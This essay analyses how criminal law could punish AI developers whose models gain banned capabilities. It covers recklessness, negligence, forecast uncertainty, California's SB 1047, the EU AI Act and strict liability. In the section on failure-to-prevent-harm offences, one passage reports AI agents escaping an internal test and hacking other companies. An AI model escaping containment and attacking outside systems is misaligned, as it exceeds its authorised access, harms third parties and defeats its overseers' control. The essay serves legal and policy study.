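Developers can fairly say that forecasts of task scores are unreliable. That is a good answer to a charge that requires knowledge, but it may be a poor one to a charge of recklessness. The table shows how the chance of scoring at least 50 changes as the standard deviation increases.

| Standard deviation | Forecast of 42 | Forecast of 60 |
|---|---|---|
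| 3 | 0.4% | More than 99.9% |
| 10 | 21% | 84% |
| 20 | 34% | 69% |
| 30 | 39% | 63% |

When the forecast is above the line, more uncertainty replaces the developer's practical certainty with real doubt, which defeats a charge of knowledge. But a 63% chance of building an illegal system is still a substantial risk. The chance stays under 50% when the forecast is below the line, no matter how uncertain the forecast is, so it can never prove knowledge. In that case, greater uncertainty makes the developer's position worse because it turns a remote risk into a substantial one.

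This argument applies only if the developer is aware of the uncertainty as well as the forecast. A developer who sincerely believes that the standard deviation is 3 is aware of only a 0.4% risk, even if an expert later shows that the correct figure was 10. Competent people make this mistake, as the DeepMind team did with its scaling law. A developer with no forecast of whether a model will be able to design a pathogen may still have good grounds for thinking it unlikely, for example because no earlier model has come close, so the lack of a forecast does not amount to a 50% chance.

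The asymmetry does give developers a reason to forecast well. Suppose the developer with the 21% risk could pay for more small trial runs that would cut the forecast's standard deviation from 10 to 3. If its present estimate is sound, there is about a 54% chance that the new forecast will put the risk below 1%, and about a 7% chance that it will put the risk above 98%, in which case the developer can cancel the run. A law that punishes only knowledge gives the developer a reason to avoid the trials, because they might reveal the higher risk. If the law also punishes recklessness, the developer is already exposed, and the trials are more likely to help it than to hurt it.

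### Accepting a risk or trusting that all will be well

An international agreement to ban certain systems would depend on courts in many countries, some of which have no category of recklessness. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, explain that most continental European systems recognise only intent and negligence, so they must classify conscious risk-taking as one or the other. Someone who foresees a possible harmful result and accepts it has *dolus eventualis*, a form of intent, while someone who foresees it but unreasonably trusts that it won't happen has only "conscious negligence".

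Suppose two executives at different companies approve training runs with the same 21% risk. One writes, "If it goes over the line, so be it." The other writes, "These forecasts are always gloomy, and it won't happen." An American jury might well find both reckless, though the second could argue that he never believed the risk was substantial. A continental court could find that the first acted intentionally and the second negligently. In Germany, negligence is a crime only where the statute expressly says so, so the second executive might have committed no offence.

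Giannini and Kwik note that some continental lawyers would draw the line by whether the person knew of a grave risk or only a minor one, rather than by the person's attitude to it. On that approach, the two executives would be in the same position, and neither would benefit from having written optimistic emails. Where attitude does matter, precautions are probably better evidence of it than words, because a developer who has arranged to stop the run if the scores rise is unlikely to have accepted the result.

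A treaty that required countries to punish "reckless" or "intentional" development would leave these differences in place. Its drafters could reduce them by describing the mental state directly, for example as awareness of a substantial risk that the system will have the capability. The treaty would then require each country to punish developers who act with that mental state, whatever the country's own law calls it.

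### Would every large training run be reckless?

Anyone who trains a model larger than any before it knows that the model may have abilities nobody predicted. If that awareness is enough for recklessness, every leading developer is reckless from the moment it starts a training run, and the mental element excludes none of them. Giannini and Kwik discuss a version of this problem for self-driving cars. Everyone knows that every machine sometimes fails, so if accepting that fact were a guilty state of mind, the law would in effect impose strict liability.

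In *People v. Hall*, the court held that a court cannot describe the conduct so generally that it leaves out what made it dangerous. "Installing a heater" carries little risk, but a Connecticut court had found a substantial risk of a fatal fire where an installer wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. Similarly, "training a large model" is too general a description. A court would need to consider what this developer knew about this run, such as that small models trained on the new data had done 20 points better at hacking.

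Measurements of earlier models can provide such a warning. If each of a developer's last few models completed more of the steps in a banned cyberattack than the one before, the developer knows which ability is growing and roughly how fast. A developer whose models have shown no sign of an ability, even on finer measures, has only the industry's general awareness that something might go wrong.

But if "substantial" depends on the size of the possible harm, even a tiny probability will qualify when the possible disaster is large enough. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert's estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths was only 1.2 percentage points higher if AI could match top virologists, but that increase amounts to an average of 1,200 deaths a year. For a system that might disempower humanity, one chance in ten thousand could seem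 substantial. The requirement that the risk be substantial would then exclude almost no one, and a developer's defence would depend on whether the risk was justified and whether taking it was a gross deviation.

Precautions matter most to that last requirement. A law-abiding developer who knew of the risk might remove dangerous data, test checkpoints often, decide in advance when to stop, and secure the model against theft. A prosecutor would point out that taking these precautions also shows the developer was aware of the danger, but awareness alone is not recklessness. A precaution counts for less if nobody expected it to do much. After Moonshot removed hacking data, for instance, its model was still far better at hacking than the previous one.

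Under the Code, jurors compare a developer's conduct with what a law-abiding person would do, so it can be a gross deviation even if every competitor does the same. Common practice is still useful evidence, because jurors don't know from their own experience what a careful AI company does.

The objection is therefore weak where a law bans a narrow ability that developers can measure as they scale up their models. It is much stronger against a ban on systems that could disempower humanity. No test measures how close a model is to having that ability, so the leading companies would all be about equally aware of the risk, and a jury could convict one of them only on reasoning that applied to the rest. Legislators who think the whole activity is unjustified could say so openly by banning training runs above a certain size. Companies would then at least know in advance what was forbidden.

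### Who decides whether the benefits justify the risk

Taking a large risk can be lawful if the purpose justifies it. The Colorado judges give the example of a surgeon who isn't reckless in performing an operation with a 75% chance of killing the patient, because the patient will certainly die without it. A developer might likewise argue that the risk is justified because a better model would speed up medical research or help software companies find flaws in their products before attackers do.

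One weakness of the comparison is that the surgeon's patient both bears the risk and receives the benefit. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the victims will have had no say in the training run and may have gained nothing from it. *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* (Robinson, 2003) describes the judgement of whether a risk is justified as a balance between competing community interests. Using dynamite may be justified to build a hospital, but the same risk might not be justified to entertain a club of explosives enthusiasts. A developer would want the jury to focus on the public benefits of the model, while a prosecutor would emphasise the race to beat a competitor.

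A developer may be reckless even if they believe the risk is justified. According to Simons, the Code's official commentary suggests that the accused must be aware that the risk is substantial, but need not be aware that it is unjustifiable. Otherwise, anybody sufficiently convinced of the value of their work could never be reckless. The legal scholar Joshua Dressler, however, would require proof that the accused realised the risk was very probably unjustifiable. That rule would make it much harder to convict a developer who sincerely believes in the benefits of AI.

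In a trial, the jury decides whether the risk was acceptable. It decides after the event, knowing that the model crossed the capability threshold, and without any official list of acceptable risks. Robinson criticises American criminal codes for defining when a person is culpable for disregarding a risk, but not which risks people may take. As a result, the next developer cannot tell from an acquittal whether the risk was permissible. The jury may have found the risk acceptable, or it may have acquitted only because of what the accused personally knew.

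Prosecutors also judge whether a risk was justified when they choose whom to charge. The guide to the Australian federal code says that claims of justification rarely arise because prosecutors tend not to bring cases where the risk was defensible. Surgeons may be able to rely on that discretion, but it is less reassuring in an industry about which the public is deeply divided, because one prosecutor may see the industry very differently from the next.

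A capability ban takes part of the question away from the jury. If legislators have banned systems that can design pathogens, a court would be unlikely to let a developer argue that such a system would benefit medicine. But if the developer was aiming for a lawful model that had some chance of gaining the banned capability, the benefits of the lawful model would still count.

The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans to a new department before development. A developer who followed an approved plan would have good evidence that it had acted as a law-abiding person would, but approval would not be a complete defence. The *Model Penal Code* protects people who reasonably rely on an official permission that turns out to be invalid, but only when their mistake is about whether their conduct is legal. Approval would also not help a developer that withheld a worrying forecast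 from the department.

### What a reasonable developer would have forecast

Criminal negligence under the Code requires the same substantial and unjustifiable risk, but the accused need not have noticed it. The failure to notice must be a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take. If a reasonable developer would have made a forecast, a developer cannot defend itself by saying that it made none.

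This question is difficult because good methods give different predictions. Suppose one method predicts a hacking score of 42 directly from compute, with a standard deviation of 4. Another predicts the loss first, then uses it to predict a score of 55, with a standard deviation of 6. The first implies a 2% chance of reaching 50 and the second an 80% chance. Someone who considered them equally reliable would put the chance at about 41%.

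A developer that honestly used only the first method would probably not be criminally negligent. Researchers have not settled which method is better, so choosing either one is at most an ordinary mistake. If the developer ran both and kept only the convenient result, it was aware of the risk and may have been reckless. The case for negligence is strongest where a developer ignored an inexpensive and widely used check, or saw that its last three forecasts had been too low and made no correction.

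The standard also changes with time, because in this field a mainstream opinion can become careless within a year or two. In an article published in January 2023, Giannini and Kwik wrote that even very optimistic projections allowed for artificial general intelligence no earlier than 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said his company's new model might already qualify. A jury would have to judge a developer by what a reasonable developer would have believed when the training run began.

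What is reasonable also depends on the person's situation. The Code's commentary, as Robinson quotes it, would take account of blindness or a heart attack but not of intelligence or temperament. It does not address a small company that cannot afford hundreds of trial runs. The company would argue that its lack of money was part of its situation, but a reasonable developer who could not afford to look for a serious danger would probably train a smaller model.

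In civil cases, American courts sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would probably have prevented. If $2 million of extra trials would have cut the chance of crossing the line from 21% to 1%, and crossing it causes $100 million of damage on average, the trials would have prevented an expected $20 million of damage. A developer that skipped them could easily lose a lawsuit. A criminal conviction would be harder to get, because the Code requires a gross deviation and the prosecutor must prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

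Simons also identifies a gap in the Code, which defines negligence as a failure to perceive a risk. Some people perceive the risk but lack the skill to avoid it. He mentions a very unskilled surgeon who knows the harm an unsteady hand can do. Similarly, an AI company might know that it must remove dangerous data and try to do so, but write a filter that barely works. If it believed the filter worked, it failed to perceive the remaining risk, so the definition of negligence covers it. If it knew its engineers lacked the skill to build one that worked, recklessness is the more natural charge.

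### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Giannini and Kwik use "negligence failures" for cases in which the usual elements of negligence do not identify any responsible human. One cause is that the accused could not foresee what the system would do, which the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls the epistemic problem. Systems that learn are hard to predict, especially if they keep learning after release, and even their designers may be unable to explain a particular output. If no reasonable person could have foreseen what the system would do, a charge of negligence fails too.

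In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", using the example of a pet robot that learns that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a child. Matthias thought one could see this as a development for which nobody was justly responsible. An offence defined by capability would narrow the gap, because the manufacturer would only have to foresee that its robot might become able to gallop, not that it would run into a child.

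Some capabilities would remain unforeseeable. If a model was about to improve as suddenly as those Du and colleagues trained, its developer could have followed the best available practice and seen no sign of it. The defence that a capability was unforeseeable would be much weaker for hacking, because developers have measured improvement in it over several generations of models.

Some of the writing on foreseeability concerns civil liability and does not carry over directly to criminal liability. Giannini and Kwik cite Gogarty and Hagger, who argue that negligence might not reach people too far removed from an accident, because the law avoids imposing unfair or burdensome duties on them. Such duties belong mainly to civil negligence, in which an injured person sues for compensation. A developer is also not distant from the capability of a model it has just trained in the way that an engineer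 may be from a crash years later and thousands of miles away.

The other difficulty is the "problem of many hands", a phrase that Dennis Thompson coined in 1980 and Helen Nissenbaum later applied to software. In Giannini and Kwik's example, a self-driving car crashes because of mischief by data labellers, a programmer's oversight, lazy quality control, a faulty sensor and a board in a hurry to make a profit. Each person's contribution may be too small, or too far from the crash, for that person to have foreseen an accident.

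The company whose forecaster and data engineer never compared their figures has the same problem. Together, the figures implied a 99% chance of crossing the line, but nobody knew that. Negligence fits this case better than knowledge, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have done without pretending that this one had reached that conclusion. A reasonable company would have updated the forecast when the data changed. It is harder to find a guilty individual, because the forecaster and the engineer both did competent work. The most likely defendant is the executive who approved the run without asking whether the forecast was current.

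Even then, prison for negligence is controversial because the accused did not choose to take the risk. Hall's 90-day sentence for a death is also much shorter than the 20 years in the Sanders–Casar bill. Published accounts of that bill mention recklessness but not negligence.

### Three developers with the same forecast

Suppose the law forbids building any system that scores 50 or more on the hacking test. Three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each forecast that their model will score 42, with a standard deviation of 10, so each has a 21% chance of breaking the law. All three models score 53.

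Alder removed hacking material from its data, tested a checkpoint every day, kept the model on isolated machines and committed in writing to stop if the score reached 45. One night the score jumped from 41 to 53, and Alder stopped the run and deleted the model within hours. Alder was aware of a substantial risk, but a prosecutor would struggle to call its conduct a gross deviation, and it can hardly have been negligent about a danger it was watching for. Deleting the model so quickly would also help Alder against a charge of possession. Under the Code, possession counts only if the accused knowingly obtained the thing or was aware of having it for long enough to get rid of it, and Alder could argue that neither was true. Alder's weak point is that it could have trained a smaller model.

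Birch's executives read the forecast and went ahead without precautions because a competitor was about to release a new product. They tested the model only when it was finished. This is the strongest case for recklessness. If one of the executives wrote that they would deal with the problem if it arose, a continental court might find *dolus eventualis*. If the model had scored 48, Birch would not have committed the completed offence, even though its executives would have acted the same way.

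Cedar filtered its data, and its managers assumed this had removed the danger. Trials on small models had shown that the filter would lower the score by only about one point, which left an 18% risk, but the managers never read the results. If the jury believes the managers, they were probably negligent rather than reckless. They could then be acquitted under a law that punishes only recklessness, even though they reduced the risk by just three percentage points more than Birch did.

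## How laws and bills deal with the uncertainty

Developers can calculate how much compute a planned model's training will use. They can forecast the model's general ability fairly well, but its particular skills much less reliably. Legislators have to decide which of these three a law should depend on. The fullest test case is California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The original bill required developers to judge before training whether a model might be dangerous, but legislators removed most of that requirement over the next six months.

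### California's judgement before training

As introduced, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that developers could expect to perform about as well. The bill required developers to decide, before training such a model, whether they could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that it would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A model had such a capability if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers also had to leave a safety margin and consider what outside experts might get the model to do by fine-tuning it.

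A developer that could rule out the danger made what the bill called a "positive safety determination." It then had to send the state a certificate explaining its reasons, under penalty of perjury. The bill did not make building a hazardous model a crime in itself. If a developer breached its duties under the bill, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

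The bill gave developers one fairly easy way to make the determination, which applied if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than an existing model that was plainly safe or had already qualified. This required forecasting only general performance, within a range that earlier models had already covered. But it didn't help the developer of a record-breaking model, and a model with lower general scores can still be better at one dangerous skill.

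The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March version, quotes Wiener's reason for using compute to decide which models the bill should cover. He said that average performance rises predictably with compute, but performance on any individual task is less predictable. At the time, the largest models had probably used about 10^25 operations. He thought nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in much larger models without testing them.

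A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that this created a catch-22, because a developer would have to train a model to test it but could not train it before making the determination. The committee answered that the coalition had misread the bill, which required a developer to decide whether it could make the determination, not to make it. The committee thought most developers probably could not make the determination before training. They could still train the model if they protected it against theft, had a way to shut it down, and followed a written testing plan.

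The committee was right about the text, but the bill still required developers to make one judgement about danger before training. A developer without a determination could not begin training if there was still an "unreasonable risk" that someone, or the model itself, would use a hazardous capability to cause a disaster. The developer could take safeguards into account, which made this judgement easier than forecasting the capability alone. Suppose a model has a 21% chance of gaining the capability and a 5% chance of being stolen. The chance of both is about 1%. If better security cuts the chance of theft to 0.5%, the chance of both falls to about 0.1%, even if the developer learns nothing more about what the model will be able to do.

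The March version also treated a developer that wrongly made a determination in good faith as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements. This rule suited the evidence well because it excused a bad forecast but required the developer to respond once it knew more. However, the 30 days ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the error, so a developer that found the capability on day 45 would have been too late.

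The protection did not cover unreasonable determinations. Under the February text, a determination was unreasonable if it was inaccurate because the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer or certain expert bodies had identified it by the time of the model's release. A court might therefore have judged a determination partly by what a competitor discovered after it was made but before the release. This is a questionable way to define foresight, although it would have given developers a good reason to keep checking their competitors' findings.

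### What perjury would have punished

The threat of perjury caused some of the fiercest opposition to the bill. CalChamber (2024), the chamber's news service, listed it among the penalties it considered excessively harsh. The startup investor Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called this categorically false because perjury requires an intentional lie, not just an incorrect prediction about a model.

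Wiener's account of the law was correct. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes California's test, under which the accused must "willfully" state that information is true while knowing it is false. Liability under this test depends on whether the developer believed the certificate when it signed, not on how the model turned out.

Suppose the state treats a score of 50 on a hacking test as hazardous, and three developers certify that they can reasonably exclude it.

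- The first developer's forecast gives a 0.4% chance of reaching 50, and its managers believe the forecast. The model scores 53. The certificate was mistaken but honest, so there was no perjury.
- The second developer's forecast gives a 21% chance. Its managers believe the forecast and know that they cannot exclude the danger, but sign anyway. The model scores only 48. They have committed perjury even though the model is legal.
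- The third developer also has a 21% forecast, states the figure in the certificate, and sincerely argues that it is low enough. The state could reject that argument as unreasonable, but the developer has not lied.

The second case would be hard to prove without an internal message or a witness. A lie about a fact is easier to prove, such as a claim that no small model showed any progress at hacking when the developer's own results showed steady improvement. Brookings notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win even fewer convictions, because intent is hard to prove. It also reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might misuse the charge. That is a reasonable worry about the burden of an investigation, but a wrong forecast would still not be a crime.

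### How the requirement disappeared

The bill's later versions gradually moved the important decisions from before training to after it.

| Version | What the developer had to do before training | New criminal liability |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2024 | Decide whether it could reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Perjury |
| April | Nothing of this kind, unless it wanted an exemption from the other duties | Perjury |
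| June | Write a safety plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk and named the tests it would run | Perjury |
| August | Write a safety plan and take "reasonable care" | None |

The April text, the California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), changed "shall" to "may", so that developers no longer had to consider the question, and renamed the favourable finding a "limited duty exemption". The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* still objected that the exemption would make developers guarantee, before training, that nobody could misuse their models. "Guarantee" overstated the test, and no developer had to seek the exemption. But the letter had a point, because few developers could honestly claim the exemption for a model larger than any before it.

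In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed removing the exemption. Under this proposal, a developer would write its safety plan before training and assess the finished model before using or releasing it.

Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that under the August amendments developers would now record their specific tests before deployment, since they might be unable to specify them before training. Calvin also says the amendments changed the standard to reasonable care because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

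The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. His main objection, which had little to do with forecasting, was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He wanted rules based on a system's actual risks and on evidence about how capabilities were developing. He was therefore objecting to the size and cost threshold, which was the part of the bill developers could most easily predict, and asking for a standard closer to the one that legislators had spent months weakening.

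### Europe's calculable threshold

The European Union's AI Act also uses compute, but only to create a presumption. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if it has high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is "presumed" to have such capabilities (quoted in Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

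The provider must notify the European AI Office within two weeks of the model meeting the requirements, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act explains that a provider can know before training ends whether the model will pass the threshold, because training takes considerable planning and the provider allocates the compute in advance. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* advises providers to estimate total compute before starting a large run.

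This is a much easier judgement than the one California first asked for. A European provider planning a run of 3 × 10^25 operations needs only arithmetic to see that it must notify. If it thinks the model will be harmless despite its size, it can present evidence and ask for an exception. Mispredicting the model's capabilities affects whether the provider gets the exception, but not its duty to notify.

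The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) defend a similar choice for a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission did not think it feasible to list the precise capabilities such a model must have. It calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but prefers it for now because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines also allow exceptions, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations only to transcribe speech, which is above the threshold but not general-purpose.

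The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to do so, apart from a few numerical criteria. That uncertainty is tolerable in a regulatory system, where the provider can argue with officials and change its conduct. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, and the penalties are fines. It would be harder to justify imprisoning someone for failing to predict how officials would weigh a list of criteria.

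### What scientists reasonably anticipate

Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice added a gene to the mousepox virus. The new virus killed mice naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. The researchers had not expected this, but later that year two other Australian scientists, Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs, argued that earlier experiments had made the result predictable.

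A White House policy on federally funded research, published in May 2024, required extra review of certain experiments if researchers "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, such as a virus that spreads more easily. The policy defined this as a result that relevant experts would expect with a non-trivial likelihood. They did not need high confidence, but a result that was technically possible and highly unlikely did not count. Under this definition, a 21% chance of a forbidden capability would qualify and a 0.4% chance probably would not.

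The policy also covered experiments that did produce a listed result, even if no one had anticipated it. Researchers therefore had to keep watching for danger after their first assessment. They could lose federal funding if they broke the rules. An AI law could likewise combine a forecast with continued testing.

The comparison is limited because a training run can improve thousands of skills at once, while a biology experiment usually changes a few known features of an organism. The policy also told biologists which kinds of pathogen and which results to consider. AI experts have far less experience than biologists of what each change to their methods will do. If they disagree about a planned model, it is unclear whose expectation should count.

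The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The office missed that deadline, which fell in early September. The order defines dangerous research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" certain results. Under that wording, officials would look at what the researchers were trying to do and what happened, and would have less need to ask what experts expected. The policy's 2024 definition is still a useful model for drafting an AI law, but it is not a settled standard.

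### Four ways to write an offence

These examples suggest several ways to avoid making criminal liability depend on an accurate forecast of a capability. The table compares four of them.

| Design | What must be proved | The moment that matters | Does the evidence allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The developer knew that the run would exceed the limit, or that it had done so | Before and during the run | Yes, because the developer can calculate and measure compute |
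| Duty to forecast and report honestly | The developer filed no forecast, or filed one it did not believe | When the report is due | Yes for a missing report, but a lie usually requires internal evidence |
| Failure to prevent harm | The company's system caused serious harm; the company must then prove that it took reasonable precautions | From development until the harm | Usually, because a court can examine the precautions |
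| Strict liability | The system has the forbidden capability | When the system gains it | Yes, if a reliable test exists; foresight is irrelevant |

Legislators could also make it an offence to continue training, or to keep a model, after discovering a dangerous capability.

### Compute in place of capability

If training above a compute threshold without permission were an offence, the accused would find it hard to claim surprise. For example, if a run uses compute at a steady rate and would reach the threshold after 29 days, then at 95% of the threshold the developer still has about a day and a half to stop.

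The main objection, which Newsom raised, is that compute is a poor measure of danger. Among released models, small ones with better training methods have often outperformed much larger ones, which supports his point. A compute threshold would therefore ban some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. The California bill later added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. The coalition that wrote to oppose the bill pointed out that, as computing gets cheaper, a competitor could train the same model six months later for less than that and escape the rules.

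Supporters of a compute threshold can reply that the law often uses a simple measure as a stand-in for danger. A speed limit applies even to a skilled driver on an empty road, and driving below it is not always safe. Wiener defended the 10^26 threshold as a clear way to exempt models that existing evidence suggested were not dangerous enough to cause a disaster. A law can also let regulators revise the number, as later versions of his bill would have done from 2027. In a criminal law, a lower limit should apply only to runs that start after its announcement, since otherwise a lawful run could become illegal partway through.

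The reply works better for an offence of training without a licence than for an offence that treats every large model as a forbidden system. A licensing offence punishes someone for avoiding a review in which reviewers can examine the danger. If the law treated compute as conclusive proof of danger, a developer could go to prison for building a large model that transcribes speech.

### Punishing dishonest forecasts

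A second option is to require developers to file a forecast before every large run, and to make it an offence to file nothing or lie. This removes the reward for deliberate ignorance. A developer would have to state, for example, that it expected a score of 42 on a named hacking test, with a 21% chance of reaching 50, but it would not be punished if an honest forecast turned out to be wrong.

California has since enacted a related but narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It forbids developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and its penalties are civil. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is already a crime, punishable by up to five years in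 prison, so Congress would mainly need to create the duty to report.

Critics can object that developers would file honest but useless reports. A developer could write "We cannot rule out significant improvements in cybersecurity", which is true of almost any model. A careful writer could also mislead without lying. The US Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a witness who gives a literally true but misleading answer does not commit perjury under the federal statute.

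Legislators could deal with much of this uncertainty by requiring developers to report a probability for each named test, the results of all relevant small models, and the accuracy of their earlier forecasts. Regulators could then check a series of forecasts, even though no single result can prove a forecast wrong. Suppose a developer gives each of ten models a 5% chance of crossing a threshold, and four of them cross it. If the forecasts were sound and the errors independent, that would happen only about once in a thousand times.

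Such a record would be strong evidence that something was wrong with the forecasts, but not of whether the developer was lying or incompetent. A regulator could require an outside forecaster in either case, but a prosecutor would still need evidence of what the developer believed. This design also punishes only dishonesty. A developer that truthfully reported a 60% chance of building a catastrophic system would have complied, and could go ahead with the run unless the law also allowed somebody to stop it.

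### Failure to prevent harm

Slabe proposes an offence for companies that fail to prevent their AI systems from causing serious harm, based on a British law on fraud. Under that law, if someone acting for a large organisation commits fraud to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not.

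Under Slabe's version, the prosecutor would have to prove that the system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include use inside the company, which matters because in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other. Investigators found that about 700 agents took part. Slabe argues that a human who did the same would have committed several crimes, but that no existing offence clearly fits the company's role.

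The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The outcome might differ among the three hypothetical developers whose models unexpectedly crossed the line, if those models later caused enough harm for the offence to apply. Alder would have a good defence because of its daily tests and quick deletion. Birch would have no defence, since it took no precautions. Cedar's managers might escape a charge of recklessness, but the company would find it hard to prove due diligence because they had never read the trial results for its data filter.

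Forecasting still matters here as one of the precautions. A court could ask whether the company made a forecast, updated it when the data changed, and acted on the result, without having to decide whether an executive was practically certain of any particular outcome.

One objection to the offence is that it makes the company prove its innocence. Slabe, who calls it a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed, replies that the company holds the evidence about its own safeguards. American law often allows this reversal for a true defence, provided that the prosecutor proves every element of the crime. The reversal is also easier to accept when a company faces a fine than when a person faces prison.

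A more serious objection for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence is that the offence applies only after harm, and if a system disempowers humanity, no court will be left to try its developer. Legislators could instead punish developers for failing to take precautions, even if no harm follows. Slabe points out that Congress already makes it a crime for a bank to willfully fail to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering. An equivalent AI offence could apply before a training run, but legislators would have to specify which precautions a developer must take, and experts have not agreed on those for the most capable systems.

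### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the prosecutor would only have to prove that the developer's model had the forbidden capability. Two US Supreme Court cases provide some support for this approach. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the court upheld the conviction of the head of a drug company that had shipped adulterated and misbranded medicines, without requiring proof that he knew about the problem. In *United States v. Park* (1975), it upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rodents in one of the company's food warehouses. Acme had about 36,000 employees, and Park had delegated sanitation to others.

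In both cases, the court reasoned that people who run businesses affecting public health can be held responsible for dangers they have the authority to prevent. *Park* allows an officer to argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but this would rarely help an AI executive, who could almost always have prevented it by cancelling the training run.

The penalties limit how widely these cases apply. Park paid a $250 fine. Slabe notes that the court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and that it presumes a crime requires fault when the punishment and stigma are severe. A developer facing up to 20 years in prison under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have a strong argument that Park's case was different.

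Strict liability also treats Alder, Birch and Cedar alike, although only Alder took the danger seriously. Slabe objects that convicting a company that did everything right weakens the message of a conviction, and may discourage useful research. Slabe is more sympathetic to strict civil liability, which the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed for advanced AI by analogy with keeping wild animals. The main purpose of civil liability is to compensate victims, so the developer's fault matters less.

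Defenders of strict liability can answer that nobody has to train a model close to the legal limit, and that developers will leave a margin if they know mistakes are no excuse. Suppose the limit is 50 points on the hacking test and a developer wants no more than a 1% chance of exceeding it. If its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, it should plan for a score of about 27. If better forecasting cuts the standard deviation to 3, it can plan for about 43. Strict liability would therefore give developers a reason to improve their forecasts without requiring courts to judge those forecasts.

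This answer is fairly persuasive for skills that grow steadily and that developers already measure. It fails for an ability that appears without warning, because the developer cannot tell how large a margin to leave. Strict liability would then work almost like a ban on large training runs, except that it would punish only the developers whose models happened to gain the ability. A modest fine and an order to delete the model would be much easier to defend in such a case than a prison sentence.

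### When the line itself is unclear

A developer can be unable to foresee a capability even when the law defines it clearly. That problem needs a different solution from legal uncertainty, where the developer knows what its model will do but not whether that is illegal.

| | The developer can foresee it fairly well | The developer cannot reliably foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear line** | Using more than 10^26 operations | Scoring 50 on a named hacking test |
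| **Unclear line** | Greatly accelerating AI research | Being able to disempower humanity |

American courts can strike down a criminal law as unconstitutionally vague if it does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that imposed a longer sentence on people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. One clause counted any crime that presented a "serious potential risk of physical injury" as a violent felony. To apply it, judges had to ignore what the person had actually done, imagine an ordinary case of the crime, and decide whether that case was risky enough. The Supreme Court held that the clause was too vague because it left unclear both what an ordinary case involved and how much risk was enough.

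The court applied the same reasoning in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), in which the government tried to deport James Dimaya, a lawful resident, after two burglary convictions. The law allowed this if burglary, by its nature, involved a "substantial risk" that the burglar would use force, and judges again had to imagine an ordinary case to decide whether it did.

Neither decision prevents a legislature from punishing people who take a substantial risk. In *Johnson*, the court accepted that juries can usually apply such a standard to what someone actually did. An offence of recklessly building a model that scores 50 on a named test would probably not be vague, because the jury would consider one developer, one run and the evidence available at the time.

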